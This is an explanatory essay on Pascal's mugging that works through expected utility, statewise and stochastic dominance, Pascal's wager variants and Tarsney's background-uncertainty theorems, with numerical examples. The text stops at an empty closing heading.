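# Dominance Reasoning Against Pascal's Mugging: What It Blocks and Where It Gives No Verdict

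## The mugger's offer and the two dominance rules

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for something small, such as a few dollars, and claims that handing it over will bring about an enormous good or prevent an enormous harm. The claim is almost certainly false. But if the agent weighs each possible result by its probability, as the standard theory of rational choice requires, a large enough promise can lead the agent to pay anyway. A Pascal-type offer is any offer that asks for a small sure payment in return for a tiny probability of gaining an enormous payoff or avoiding an enormous harm.

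Many people think an agent who pays the mugger has gone wrong. One response is to use a weaker rule, dominance, which rejects an option only when another is at least as good in every respect that counts and better in some. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) defends dominance reasoning partly because it lets an agent refuse such offers. The rule is very hard to dispute, and it never multiplies a probability by a payoff, which is the one operation the mugger relies on. Its protection against the mugger depends on which form of the rule the agent adopts and what the defence is supposed to achieve.

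### The threat and the bargain

The name comes from Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every finite sacrifice that belief requires. Critics can easily reply that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that the infinite expected values on all sides arguably cancel. Yudkowsky (2007) removed the infinity in *Pascal's Mugging*, the blog post that named the problem. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

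The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion threes high. The number in the threat has one more arrow, 3↑↑↑↑3, but is still finite.

Yudkowsky argues that doubt grows too slowly to offset the growing threat. He imagines a reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which every extra bit in the shortest program describing a hypothesis halves its probability. It takes many bits to describe a world in which a stranger controls the computer that runs the universe, so that hypothesis starts with a tiny probability. Specifying the number of victims takes few additional bits, because a few symbols are enough to express it. Another arrow adds a few more bits, which divides the probability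 by a modest factor but multiplies the stakes by a vastly larger one. Opposite possibilities, such as that paying triggers the killing, help only if they cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by such a stake, determines the choice.

Yudkowsky would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of where the reasoning fails. Penalizing hypotheses that need a huge computation would solve the problem, but he thought this was a hack because the same penalty would favour the view that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. His practical worry was that an AI built to reason in this way would lack the human readiness to dismiss the stranger as absurd.

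*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into a bargain and uses numbers small enough to check by hand. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a multiple of its contents. Pascal grants a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal answers that the chance shrinks as the promise grows. A man who might bring back 100 livres, for example, is much less likely to bring back 20,000. To get around this good objection, the mugger claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness, so that, if he has them, a bigger promise is no harder to keep. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

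The rest is arithmetic. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is 10¹⁸, and 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100. Subtracting the 1 Util in the wallet leaves an expected surplus of 99. Pascal can find no flaw in this and hands the wallet over. (In a sequel, Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, gives him a friend who advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.)

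Bostrom's Pascal is unusually vulnerable to the mugger because he regards 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, recognizes no upper limit to value, does not discount the future and is not averse to risk. An agent who valued each extra day less than the last might make the same calculation and keep the wallet.

### Expected utility and a worked example

A few definitions make it possible to state the problem exactly. A state is a way the world might be that settles what each option yields: the coin lands heads, say, or the mugger would keep his word if paid. A payoff is what an option yields in a given state. An option's prospect consists of the probabilities it gives to its possible payoffs, without regard to which state yields which payoff. Utility is a number that measures how good a payoff is, and a utility scale is unbounded if, for any value, some outcome is worth more.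 The expected utility of an option is then the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes of option A and P(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A. Expected utility theory directs the agent to an option for which this sum is highest.

Suppose an agent can pay 5 units of whatever they value for a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of gaining 10¹⁵ units. Refusing yields 0 for certain. Paying yields 10¹⁵ − 5 with probability 10⁻¹², and −5 otherwise. The expected gain from paying is 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 units, or 995 after subtracting the price. An agent who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility is linear in units, must therefore pay, and would have to pay at any price below 1,000. Someone who accepted one such offer a day would wait about 2.7 billion years, on average, for a win.

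The mugger's argument depends heavily on the condition that utility is linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that expected utility theory does not by itself imply that an outcome twice as good has twice the utility; any scale that rises with goodness is consistent with it. If losing 5 units has a utility of −5, paying has the higher expected utility only when the utility of winning exceeds about 5 trillion. On the linear scale, the utility of winning is 200 times that threshold. On a scale that levels off early enough, it is below the threshold, and the expected utility maximizer keeps the 5 units. The mugger therefore needs an agent who maximizes expected utility on a scale that keeps rising.

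### Two forms of dominance

One option statewise dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose someone offers a choice between two tickets on a coin toss. One pays $1 on heads, the other pays $2 on heads, and both pay nothing on tails. The $2 ticket is better if the coin lands heads and no worse if it lands tails, so it statewise dominates the $1 ticket whatever the probability of heads.

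In an example from *Exceeding Expectations*, the Heads ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing on tails, while the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. Neither ticket statewise dominates the other, because each pays more on one side of the coin. Still, it is hard to see why anyone who cares only about money would take the Heads ticket, which gives the same chance of a smaller prize.

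Stochastic dominance accounts for this. One option stochastically dominates another when it is at least as likely to reach each payoff level and more likely to reach at least one. That is, O dominates P when Pr(O ≥ x) ≥ Pr(P ≥ x) for every payoff x, with strict inequality for at least one x. (Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance to distinguish it from less demanding, higher-order relations.) The two tickets compare as follows.

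| Payoff level | Heads ticket: probability of at least this much | Tails ticket: probability of at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Tails ticket is never behind and is ahead at $2, so it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket.

Anyone who accepts the statewise rule can reach the stochastic one by adding the premise that which options are permissible depends only on the prospects available. Tarsney takes this argument from Easwaran and Bader. The ticket that pays $2 on heads statewise dominates the Heads ticket, so an agent who has to choose between those two must reject the Heads ticket. The Tails ticket has the same prospect as the $2-on-heads ticket, an even chance of $2 or nothing. Given the added premise, replacing the $2-on-heads ticket with the Tails ticket cannot make the Heads ticket permissible, so the agent must reject it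 in that choice too. The general argument works in the same way. If one option stochastically dominates another, and the states are divided into many equally likely pieces with each option's payoffs ordered from worst to best, the first option's payoff is at least as good at every position and better at some position. The first option therefore statewise dominates the second once their payoffs are reordered.

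Someone might resist the premise because they dislike tails, and so prefer winning nothing with a Heads ticket to winning nothing with a Tails ticket. Tarsney answers that this preference belongs in the value of the payoffs. Once it is included, the two ways of winning nothing are no longer equally good, and the Tails ticket no longer dominates. Reshuffling payoffs among equally likely states is harmless as long as the payoffs include everything the agent cares about.

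An option can do worse in some states, or even in most of them, without being dominated. The Tails ticket dominates the Heads ticket even though it does worse whenever the coin lands heads. Similarly, suppose a raffle ticket costs $1 and wins $500 in one of 1,000 equally likely states. Buying it leaves the buyer worse off in the other 999 states, and it is a poor bet by expected value as well. Keeping the dollar still does not dominate buying the ticket, because the buyer is $499 ahead in the winning state. Buying does not dominate keeping the dollar either. When neither option dominates the other, dominance gives no verdict, meaning that it forbids neither.

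### Why dominance appeals

Dominance needs only a ranking of the payoffs from worse to better, while expected utility also needs a utility scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry and unencumbered is best, being dry with an umbrella to carry comes next, and getting wet is worst. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for these outcomes, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The better choice therefore changes even though the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Dominance gives no verdict in either case, since leaving the umbrella gives a higher chance of the best outcome but also a higher chance of the worst.

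This makes dominance less informative but much safer. When one option stochastically dominates another and both have finite expectations, the dominant option has the higher expected utility on every scale that respects the ranking of outcomes. An agent can be sure of the comparison without deciding how much better a quadrillion happy days is than one, which is the sort of judgment the mugger exploits.

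Tarsney also gives an informal argument for the rule. Suppose someone wants to defend choosing P even though O stochastically dominates it. They could point to a good outcome that P might produce, but O is at least as likely to produce one at least as good. Nor does it help to object that O might turn out badly, since P is at least as likely to turn out at least as badly. That leaves no reason to choose P over O.

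Hardly any decision theorist rejects stochastic dominance. Rank-dependent and risk-weighted expected utility theory, the best-known rivals to the standard view, drop one or more of its axioms but keep stochastic dominance. The original version of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, allowed violations, and its successor replaced it largely for that reason. The remaining disagreement is about special cases where gambles have no finite expectation or an agent cannot compare the payoffs.

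Decision theorists have also long disagreed about cases in which the choice itself is evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each state. Causal decision theory favours taking both, but evidential decision theory, which uses the probability of each outcome given the act, favours taking only the closed box. Tarsney points out that the two camps disagree about which probabilities matter. Both reject options that are stochastically dominated under the probabilities they consider relevant.

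### Permitting refusal and forbidding payment

A defence against the mugger could aim to show either that a rational agent may refuse to pay or that a rational agent must refuse. The second claim is stronger, because a theory that permits refusal without requiring it also permits payment. If two agents with the same beliefs and values met the same mugger, one could pay and the other refuse, and both would be rational under the theory. The two aims are easy to confuse because most people who learn that they may keep their wallet will keep it.

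Tarsney wants refusal to be permissible, and he is thinking more of charity than of muggings. A donor can support public health work that is fairly likely to do a good deal, or a project with a minuscule chance of an astronomically good result. A simple expected value calculation can favour the second even when its chance of success is around 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney's intuition is that the long shot is "rationally optional", so the donor may back it or decline. That seems right for the donor, since few would call it irrational to back a remote but noble cause. It is less satisfying for Bostrom's Pascal. It would not be enough for Yudkowsky's AI, because the designer wants a guarantee that the machine will not sacrifice everything because of a stranger's story, and a theory that merely permits the machine to decline does not provide one.

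The two aims also require different versions of dominance. The usual rule is a necessary condition: an option is permissible only if no available option stochastically dominates it. To forbid payment with this rule, one has to find an available option that dominates paying. But the rule cannot establish that refusing is permissible, even if no option dominates refusing, because some further principle might still forbid it. For example, an agent who accepts both dominance and expected utility maximization, with utility linear in units, still has to pay the 5 units. To get permission from dominance, Tarsney has to make the condition sufficient as well as necessary, so that an option is permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. This dominance-only theory is far more controversial than the usual rule.

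## What dominance says about a single offer

In the running example, the agent can pay 5 units for a 10⁻¹² chance of gaining 10¹⁵ units. The two relevant states are that the mugger would keep his word if the agent paid and that he would not.

| | Mugger honest (probability 10⁻¹²) | Mugger lying (probability 1 − 10⁻¹²) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10¹⁵ − 5 | −5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Paying is better if the mugger is honest and refusing is better if he is lying, so neither option statewise dominates the other. Neither option stochastically dominates the other either. Refusing is certain to yield at least 0, while paying has only a 10⁻¹² chance of doing so. But only paying can yield 10¹⁵ − 5, also with a probability of 10⁻¹².

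When refusing has a sure payoff, it dominates paying only if paying has no chance of ending higher, so lowering the probability that the mugger is honest to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ doesn't make refusing dominant. Even if the mugger were 99 percent likely to be honest, paying would not dominate refusing, because the agent might lose 5 units. Reasoning by dominance alone, people could therefore turn down offers that almost anyone would accept.

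An agent could get a verdict by giving the mugger's honesty a probability of exactly zero. Paying would then yield −5 for certain, so refusing would stochastically dominate it. But many philosophers think a rational agent should reserve probability zero for contradictions, a requirement known as regularity. The usual reason, given in Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), is that someone who is certain of a claim that could be false will stay certain whatever evidence turns up later. A stranger with magic powers is wildly improbable but not contradictory, so an agent who accepts regularity has to give the mugger's honesty a probability above zero.

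### The "either way" argument

Suppose the mugger threatens a harm of 10¹⁵ units unless the agent pays 5. The agent might give a quick argument for refusing: "Either the harm comes or it does not, and either way I keep my money."

| | Harm comes | No harm comes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −10¹⁵ − 5 | −5 |
| Refuse | −10¹⁵ | 0 |

Refusing seems to statewise dominate paying because it is 5 units better in both columns, but the table leaves out that the harm is more likely if the agent refuses. The only reason to pay the mugger is that paying might prevent the harm. Dominance reasoning that leaves out this kind of effect would also rule out vaccines. Skipping the injection spares me a sore arm whether or not I catch flu this winter, but people get vaccinated to lower their chance of flu.

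Statewise dominance therefore requires that the probability of each state not depend on which option the agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* states this assumption when it introduces expected utility. For a causal decision theorist, the choice must not influence the state, and for an evidential theorist it must not be evidence about the state. Only the second requirement fails in Newcomb's problem, but both fail here, because refusing a sincere mugger would bring about the harm and would also be evidence that the harm is coming. Neither theorist can accept the "either way" argument.

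The repair is to define the states by what would happen after each choice. There are four possibilities.

| State | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes only if the agent refuses | −5 | −10¹⁵ |
| Harm comes whatever the agent does | −10¹⁵ − 5 | −10¹⁵ |
| No harm comes whatever the agent does | −5 | 0 |
| Harm comes only if the agent pays | −10¹⁵ − 5 | 0 |

The agent's choice doesn't affect which of these four states is true, unless the mugger picks his victims by predicting who will pay. Refusing is better in three of the states, but paying is better if the threat is sincere, so neither option statewise dominates the other.

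The stochastic rule avoids the mistake more easily, because it starts from the probability each option gives to each payoff. Suppose the mugger is either sincere, with probability 10⁻¹², or bluffing. Paying then yields −5 for certain, while refusing yields 0 with probability 1 − 10⁻¹² and −10¹⁵ otherwise. Refusing has the better chance of at least 0, but paying has the better chance of at least −5, so there is no verdict. (The threat also swaps the safe option and the gamble. An agent who turns down the mugger's bargain out of dislike for risk might give in to his threat for the same reason.)

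### Offers that dominance rules out

Dominance blocks some offers. In the simplest, paying leaves the agent worse off in every state. If the mugger asks for 5 units and promises to return 4, the agent loses at least 1 by paying, so refusing dominates paying however trustworthy the mugger is.

Dominance also rules out paying more than necessary. Suppose one mugger will accept either 5 or 6 units for the same promise. Paying 5 leaves the agent 1 unit better off whether or not he is honest, so it statewise dominates paying 6. If the two prices come from different muggers, paying 5 no longer statewise dominates, because the mugger asking for 6 might be honest while the one asking for 5 is lying. But if they are equally likely to be honest, paying 5 still stochastically dominates paying 6. Neither comparison determines whether the agent should pay anyone.

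A more promising reply to the mugger is that the money could do more good elsewhere. Suppose the agent could give the 5 units to a research project with a 2 × 10⁻¹² chance of producing the same 10¹⁵ units. Funding the project costs the same as paying the mugger and has twice the chance of success, so it stochastically dominates paying him. Dominance therefore rules out paying the mugger, even though keeping the money does not dominate paying him. The agent may either fund the project or keep the 5 units, since neither dominates the other. An agent who always had such a project available would be required to refuse the mugger, not just permitted to.

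The mugger can get around it by promising more. Suppose he raises the prize to 10¹⁶ units and the agent thinks he is no less likely to deliver it. The table gives the chance of reaching each payoff level.

| Payoff level | Research project | Mugger's original offer | Mugger's raised offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ − 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10¹⁶ − 5 | 0 | 0 | 10⁻¹² |

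The project no longer dominates, because only the mugger offers any chance of the highest payoff. He can easily raise his promise, and if the agent's doubts grow with it, that doesn't restore the project's dominance unless the agent becomes certain he won't deliver. Even if the agent cuts the probability of the larger prize to 10⁻²⁰, the mugger is still more likely than the project to deliver it.

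A defender of this reply could deny that the project's benefits stop at 10¹⁵, because any use of the money might have a minute chance of leading to 10¹⁶ units or more. If, for every payoff the mugger might name, the project is at least as likely as his offer to yield that much or more, the project dominates again. This may well be the case, but the agent now has to compare minute probabilities at every payoff level the mugger names, with almost no evidence about any of them.

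### The opposite mugger

For all the agent knows, some unseen being rewards people who refuse muggers, so refusing might also win an enormous prize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a precedent, the "Professor's God" discussed by Michael Martin and J. L. Mackie. This God rewards people for remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest.

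Let p be the probability that paying brings 10¹⁵ units and q the probability that refusing does.

| | Mugger honest (p) | Opposite mugger (q) | Neither (1 − p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10¹⁵ − 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 10¹⁵ | 0 |

Refusing also does better than paying in the state added by the new column. But paying still does better if the mugger is honest, so neither option statewise dominates the other, whatever the values of p and q.

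The expected gain from paying is now 10¹⁵ × (p − q) − 5. If p and q are equal, the two prizes cancel and the agent does better to refuse and save the 5 units. But if p is 10⁻¹² and q is 10 percent lower, the expected gain is 95 units, and an agent who maximizes expected utility on a linear scale must still pay. With p still at 10⁻¹², refusing is better only if q is more than 99.5 percent of p, or more than 99.95 percent if both prizes are ten times larger. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt, in *Pascal's Mugging*, that such opposite possibilities would cancel.

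The opposite mugger is more useful under stochastic dominance. If he is at least as likely as the honest one (q is at least as high as p) and his prize is at least as large, refusing gives at least as good a chance of the great prize and saves the 5 units, so it stochastically dominates paying. If p is even slightly higher than q, or his prize is smaller, dominance gives no verdict.

It is hard to know whether the mugger is more likely to reward payment than refusal. The agent has met someone who claims to reward payment and nobody who claims to reward refusal. The word of a man demanding money in the street is very weak evidence, but even that is enough to put p above q. On the other hand, a being with unlimited power has no obvious need for five dollars, and a test of gullibility might better explain the demand. I don't think either point settles the matter.

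Defenders of Pascal's wager face a similar comparison when critics point to rival gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts James Cargile's example, in which each real number has its own god, and that god prefers contemplating the number to any other activity. William Lycan and George Schlesinger reply that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than the rivals, and so more probable. But when every god offers an infinite reward, the expected utilities tie even if the probabilities differ, so Schlesinger needs an extra rule that favours the more probable god. The mugger doesn't need this rule because his prize is finite, so any difference in probability already affects the expected utility.

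### Pascal's dominance arguments

Dominance can also favour accepting an offer, and Pascal used it that way. *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (Hacking, 1972) distinguishes three arguments in Pascal's notes, known as dominance, expectation and dominating expectation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dominance argument with numbers. If God exists, believers receive an infinite reward and non-believers an infinite punishment. If God does not exist, believers enjoy 250 units of earthly happiness and non-believers only 200, because they miss the comforts of religion. Believing is better in both cases. In the expectation argument, God's existence has a probability of one half, and the agent compares expected utilities. The argument from dominating expectation doesn't need that assumption, since any positive probability of an infinite reward gives belief an infinite expected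 utility. Belief therefore has the higher expected utility at every positive probability the agent might assign to God's existence, which is a second kind of dominance.

Pascal anticipated an objection to the simple dominance argument from an opponent who says "I may perhaps wager too much." If religious life requires sacrifice, a happy hedonist may do better than a miserable puritan when there is no God. Belief then does worse in one state, so dominance gives no verdict. Dominance also gives no verdict on the mugger's offer, because handing over 5 units leaves you worse off if the mugger doesn't deliver.

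At the end of his discussion, Pascal denies that wagering for God requires any sacrifice. He says the person who wagers will become faithful, humble and generous, and will gain in this life too. If so, the worst result of wagering is better than the best result of not wagering, which Hájek calls "superduperdominance". This needs no independence condition, because wagering gives the better result however the choice affects the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is valid even if God's existence is impossible, so the only remaining question is whether religious life really is better on earth.

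The case for wagering is less clear when the worst result of wagering merely equals the best result of not wagering. A strict atheist, who gives God probability zero, would then expect the same result from both options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* report that Hájek doubts whether this relation is strong enough to make wagering rationally required.

The argument from dominating expectation, which most people mean by "Pascal's wager", has a different problem. Hájek points out that someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright. So does wagering only if a die lands 6, or only if a meteor tunnels through a mountain. Even going for a beer has infinite expected utility, because the drinker might still end up wagering for God. Every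 action ties for best, and Pascal's premises give no reason to prefer wagering outright. Schlesinger's rule of raising the probability of the prize would break the tie. Hájek finds the rule plausible, but Pascal never appeals to it, so the original argument remains invalid.

A finite prize avoids this objection. In the running example, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay halves the expected gain from 995 units to 497.5, so paying outright is better. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain that a large enough finite reward can replace Pascal's infinite one. In any finite audience, someone assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence, and a reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade everyone else. The mugger's task is easier because he has to persuade only one person.

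### Tarsney's four wagers

*Exceeding Expectations* compares expected utility with the dominance-only theory in four versions of Pascal's wager. The numbers in brackets are probabilities.

| Version | Option A | Option B | Expected utility | Dominance-only theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 10 (1) | 9 (0.99), +∞ (0.01) | Choose B | Either |
| Costless | 10 (1) | 10 (0.99), +∞ (0.01) | Choose B | Choose B |
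| Differing chances | 10 (0.99), +∞ (0.01) | 10 (0.9), +∞ (0.1) | Either | Choose B |
| Angry God | −∞ (0.09), 9 (0.9), +∞ (0.01) | −∞ (0.01), 9 (0.9), +∞ (0.09) | Undefined | Choose B |

The costly wager has the same structure as the mugger's offer. Option A guarantees at least 10, while option B is the only one with a chance of more. Removing the cost of 1 unit removes the agent's freedom to decline, because B is then never worse than A and might be infinitely better. The same would happen to an agent whose mugger asked for nothing. (Tarsney mostly sets aside background uncertainty in these cases, meaning uncertainty about value that the choice does not affect. Enough of it can make some costly wagers compulsory too.)

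In the version with differing chances, both options have infinite expected utility, but B gives ten times the chance of the infinite payoff. In the angry God version, each option mixes infinite gains with infinite losses, so its expected utility is undefined. Dominance still favours B because it has a higher chance of the infinite reward and a lower chance of the infinite punishment.

Tarsney suggests that the case of differing chances answers Hájek's objection, since a mixed strategy lowers the chance of the infinite payoff. This works when wagering requires no finite sacrifice. In the version where it does, an agent who tosses a coin and takes B only on heads has a 0.505 chance of getting at least 10, compared with 0.01 for choosing B outright, but the coin toss cuts the chance of the infinite payoff from 0.01 to 0.005. Neither strategy dominates the other, so the dominance-only theory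 permits both. Schlesinger's rule would still require B outright, however large the finite sacrifice.

Some of the contrast between the two theories depends on the infinite payoffs. Replacing +∞ with 10¹⁵ and −∞ with −10¹⁵ leaves the four dominance verdicts unchanged, because the payoffs keep their ranking. With these finite payoffs on a linear scale, B has the higher expected utility in all four versions. B's expected utility is about ten times A's in the version with differing chances, and in the angry God version it is about 8 × 10¹³, while A's is about −8 × 10¹³. The theories then disagree only about the costly wager, where expected utility requires the agent to pay and the dominance-only theory lets the agent decline.

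## Stochastic dominance as the whole theory of choice

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that rational choice under uncertainty requires only avoiding stochastically dominated options, with no further rules about risk or utility. On this view, an agent may decline to pay in the costly version of Pascal's wager, whereas expected utility theory requires payment. Tarsney calls the view "radically revisionary" and knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski.

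Taken alone, the theory is very permissive. It lets the agent either pay the mugger or refuse him, and it is similarly permissive about choices that don't involve muggers. Suppose that only lives matter, and that all lives matter equally. One rescue plan saves 1,000 people with probability 0.5, and another saves 10 people with probability 0.51. Nearly everyone would choose the first plan, but the second has a slightly better chance of saving at least 10, so neither dominates and the theory permits both. It even permits choosing a 1 percent chance of saving 1,001 people over saving 1,000 for certain.

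Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to replace expected value entirely with a rule as weak as stochastic dominance. The post's title suggests using dominance only as a backup when expected values fail.

However, the standard axioms of expected utility theory are no stricter about a single pair of options. They allow any utility scale that rises with the number of lives saved, so an agent can satisfy them while preferring the 0.51 chance of saving 10, or any other option that its alternative does not dominate. The axioms add a requirement of consistency across many choices.

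Getting the sensible answer in the rescue case requires a reason why the agent should maximize the expected number of lives saved. The traditional reason is that maximizing expected value is almost certain to beat any other policy over an endless series of independent gambles, but nobody faces an endless series. Tarsney thinks dominance can supply a better reason, because real agents are uncertain about much more than the gamble in front of them.

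### How background uncertainty creates dominance

Someone choosing a fund for their retirement savings presumably cares about their total wealth at retirement, which also depends on their house and other investments. In Tarsney's terms, an option's simple payoff is what the option itself yields, and the background payoff is the value the agent ends up with whatever they choose. The overall payoff is the sum of the two. Background uncertainty is uncertainty about the background payoff, which is by definition independent of both the agent's choice and the simple payoff.

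His main example compares doing nothing with a gamble that has even odds of saving two lives or causing one death. When the choice is considered in isolation, stochastic dominance gives no verdict, because doing nothing guarantees at least 0 and only the gamble can reach 2.

Now suppose the agent cares about the total value of the world and does not know how much there is already. Pick any level x that this total might reach. The gamble helps the agent reach x if it wins and the background payoff falls short of x by no more than 2. It hurts if it loses and the background payoff is at x or less than 1 above it. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x whenever

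Pr(x − 2 ≤ background < x) > Pr(x ≤ background < x + 1).

If this holds for every x, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing. The stretch below x is twice as long as the stretch above it, so the inequality can fail only where the background probability density rises steeply. The inequality always holds if the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3. If the distribution has a single peak, a steep rise can occur only in the left tail, where the density increases toward the peak.

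The effect is easy to calculate with a Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves placed back to back. When centred on zero, it has density (1/(2b)) × e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b sets how widely it spreads. With b = 10, the two options compare as follows.

| Overall payoff level | Do nothing: probability of at least this much | Gamble: probability of at least this much |
|---|---|---|
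| −20 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.435 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.072 |

The gamble gives a higher chance of reaching each of these levels, and every other level. With this background, doing nothing no longer guarantees an outcome of at least 0, which was the argument for it, and the gamble is more likely to produce one. The gamble does not statewise dominate, because an agent who loses is one life worse off than if they had done nothing, whatever the background. A scale of about 2.1 is already enough for stochastic dominance here.

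Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz independently discovered the same phenomenon in their work on stochastic dominance under independent noise. They proved that if two gambles have finite expected values and one is higher, some independent background makes that gamble stochastically dominate the other. No independent background can make a gamble dominate unless its expected value is higher, and none can undo a dominance relation that already holds between the simple payoffs. Background uncertainty can therefore add verdicts but not remove them, and when the expected values differ, any new verdict favors the gamble with the higher one.

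### The two theorems

Tarsney asks how much background is enough. For options O and P, let Δ(x) be the difference between their chances of a simple payoff of at least x:

Δ(x) = Pr(O ≥ x) − Pr(P ≥ x).

Let Δ⁺ be the size of this difference where O is ahead and Δ⁻ its size where P is ahead. The total area under Δ⁺ is the upside of choosing O, the total area under Δ⁻ is the downside, and the upside minus the downside is the difference in expected value. Write β for the density of the background payoff. The Sufficiency Theorem says that O stochastically dominates P if

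∫Δ⁺(x) dx ÷ ∫Δ⁻(x) dx > max β(x + y)/β(x),

where the maximum covers all x and every distance y shorter than the range of simple payoffs over which the options differ. In words, the ratio of upside to downside has to exceed the largest factor by which the background density can change across that range. For the gamble of +2 or −1, the upside is 1 and the downside is 0.5, a ratio of 2. The range is 3, which gives back the factor of 2 over a distance of 3.

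With a Laplace background, the right-hand side is e^(r/b), where r is the range. This approaches 1 as b grows, so for large enough b, the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates the other.

The result is useful only if the background density β does not fall too quickly in the tails. Tarsney requires exponential or heavier tails, meaning that far enough from the centre, in both directions, β stays at or above the density of some Laplace distribution. In practice he uses a slightly stronger condition, which he calls large tails, under which the rate |β′(x)|/β(x) never exceeds some fixed number. For a Laplace distribution with scale b, the rate is 1/b everywhere. A normal distribution fails the condition because its rate increases without limit away from the centre.

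The Necessity Theorem works in the other direction. O stochastically dominates P only if

max Δ(x) > max ∫Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy,

with both maxima taken over x. The left side is the most that choosing O adds to the chance of any simple payoff level. The right side is the most that O's downside takes away from the chance of any overall payoff level, once the background is included.

This is the theorem that protects against Pascal's mugging. If we start with a gamble that has a good expected value and repeatedly multiply its prize by 1,000 while dividing the prize's probability by 1,000, the gamble becomes more Pascalian but its expected value stays the same. The left side of the inequality shrinks toward zero along with the probability of the prize, while the right side does not, so at some point the gamble must stop dominating. For any fixed background and any real sacrifice, there is therefore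 a probability below which no prize, however large, can make the gamble compulsory.

(The 2019 version of *Exceeding Expectations* calls these results the Upper Bound and Lower Bound Theorems. The 2020 version renames them without altering the inequalities, and measures the spread of the background by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half, instead of by the shortest interval that holds half the probability. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued *Exceeding Expectations* as Working Paper No. 3-2020.)

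### Ordinary gambles and long shots

To show how the theory separates everyday risks from Pascalian ones, Tarsney uses a deliberately small background, a Laplace distribution with 95 percent of its probability between −500 and +500 lives (a scale of about 167). The gamble costs one life with probability 0.5, wins a prize with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. He also tries a Cauchy distribution with the same 95 percent interval but much heavier tails.

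| Prize in lives | Higher expected value than doing nothing if p exceeds | Dominant with Laplace background if p exceeds | Dominant with Cauchy background if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25226 | 0.25969 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030047 | 0.009452 |

For the small prize, dominance and expected value give different results only for probabilities between 0.25 and about 0.252. For the large prize, the Laplace threshold is twelve times the expected value threshold, and the agent is free to choose either option between the two. Raising the prize again, to 2 million lives, would lower the expected value threshold to 0.00000025 but leave the dominance threshold at about 0.0030.

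The Cauchy thresholds are higher than the Laplace thresholds, so the Cauchy background produces less dominance despite its heavier tails. This is because a Cauchy background with this 95 percent interval is more concentrated in the middle, with an interquartile range of about 79 lives, compared with about 231 for the Laplace. Once the tails are heavy enough, the spread of the bulk of the probability matters more than how heavy the tails are.

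With Laplace background uncertainty at a scale of just 3 lives, the earlier rescue plan with a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 people stochastically dominates the one with a 0.51 chance of saving 10. This largely answers Sempere, because the absurd permissions disappear for anyone with even a little uncertainty about the rest of the world. It does not answer a critic who thinks the choice should be obvious without any background uncertainty.

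### The price of the mugger's offer

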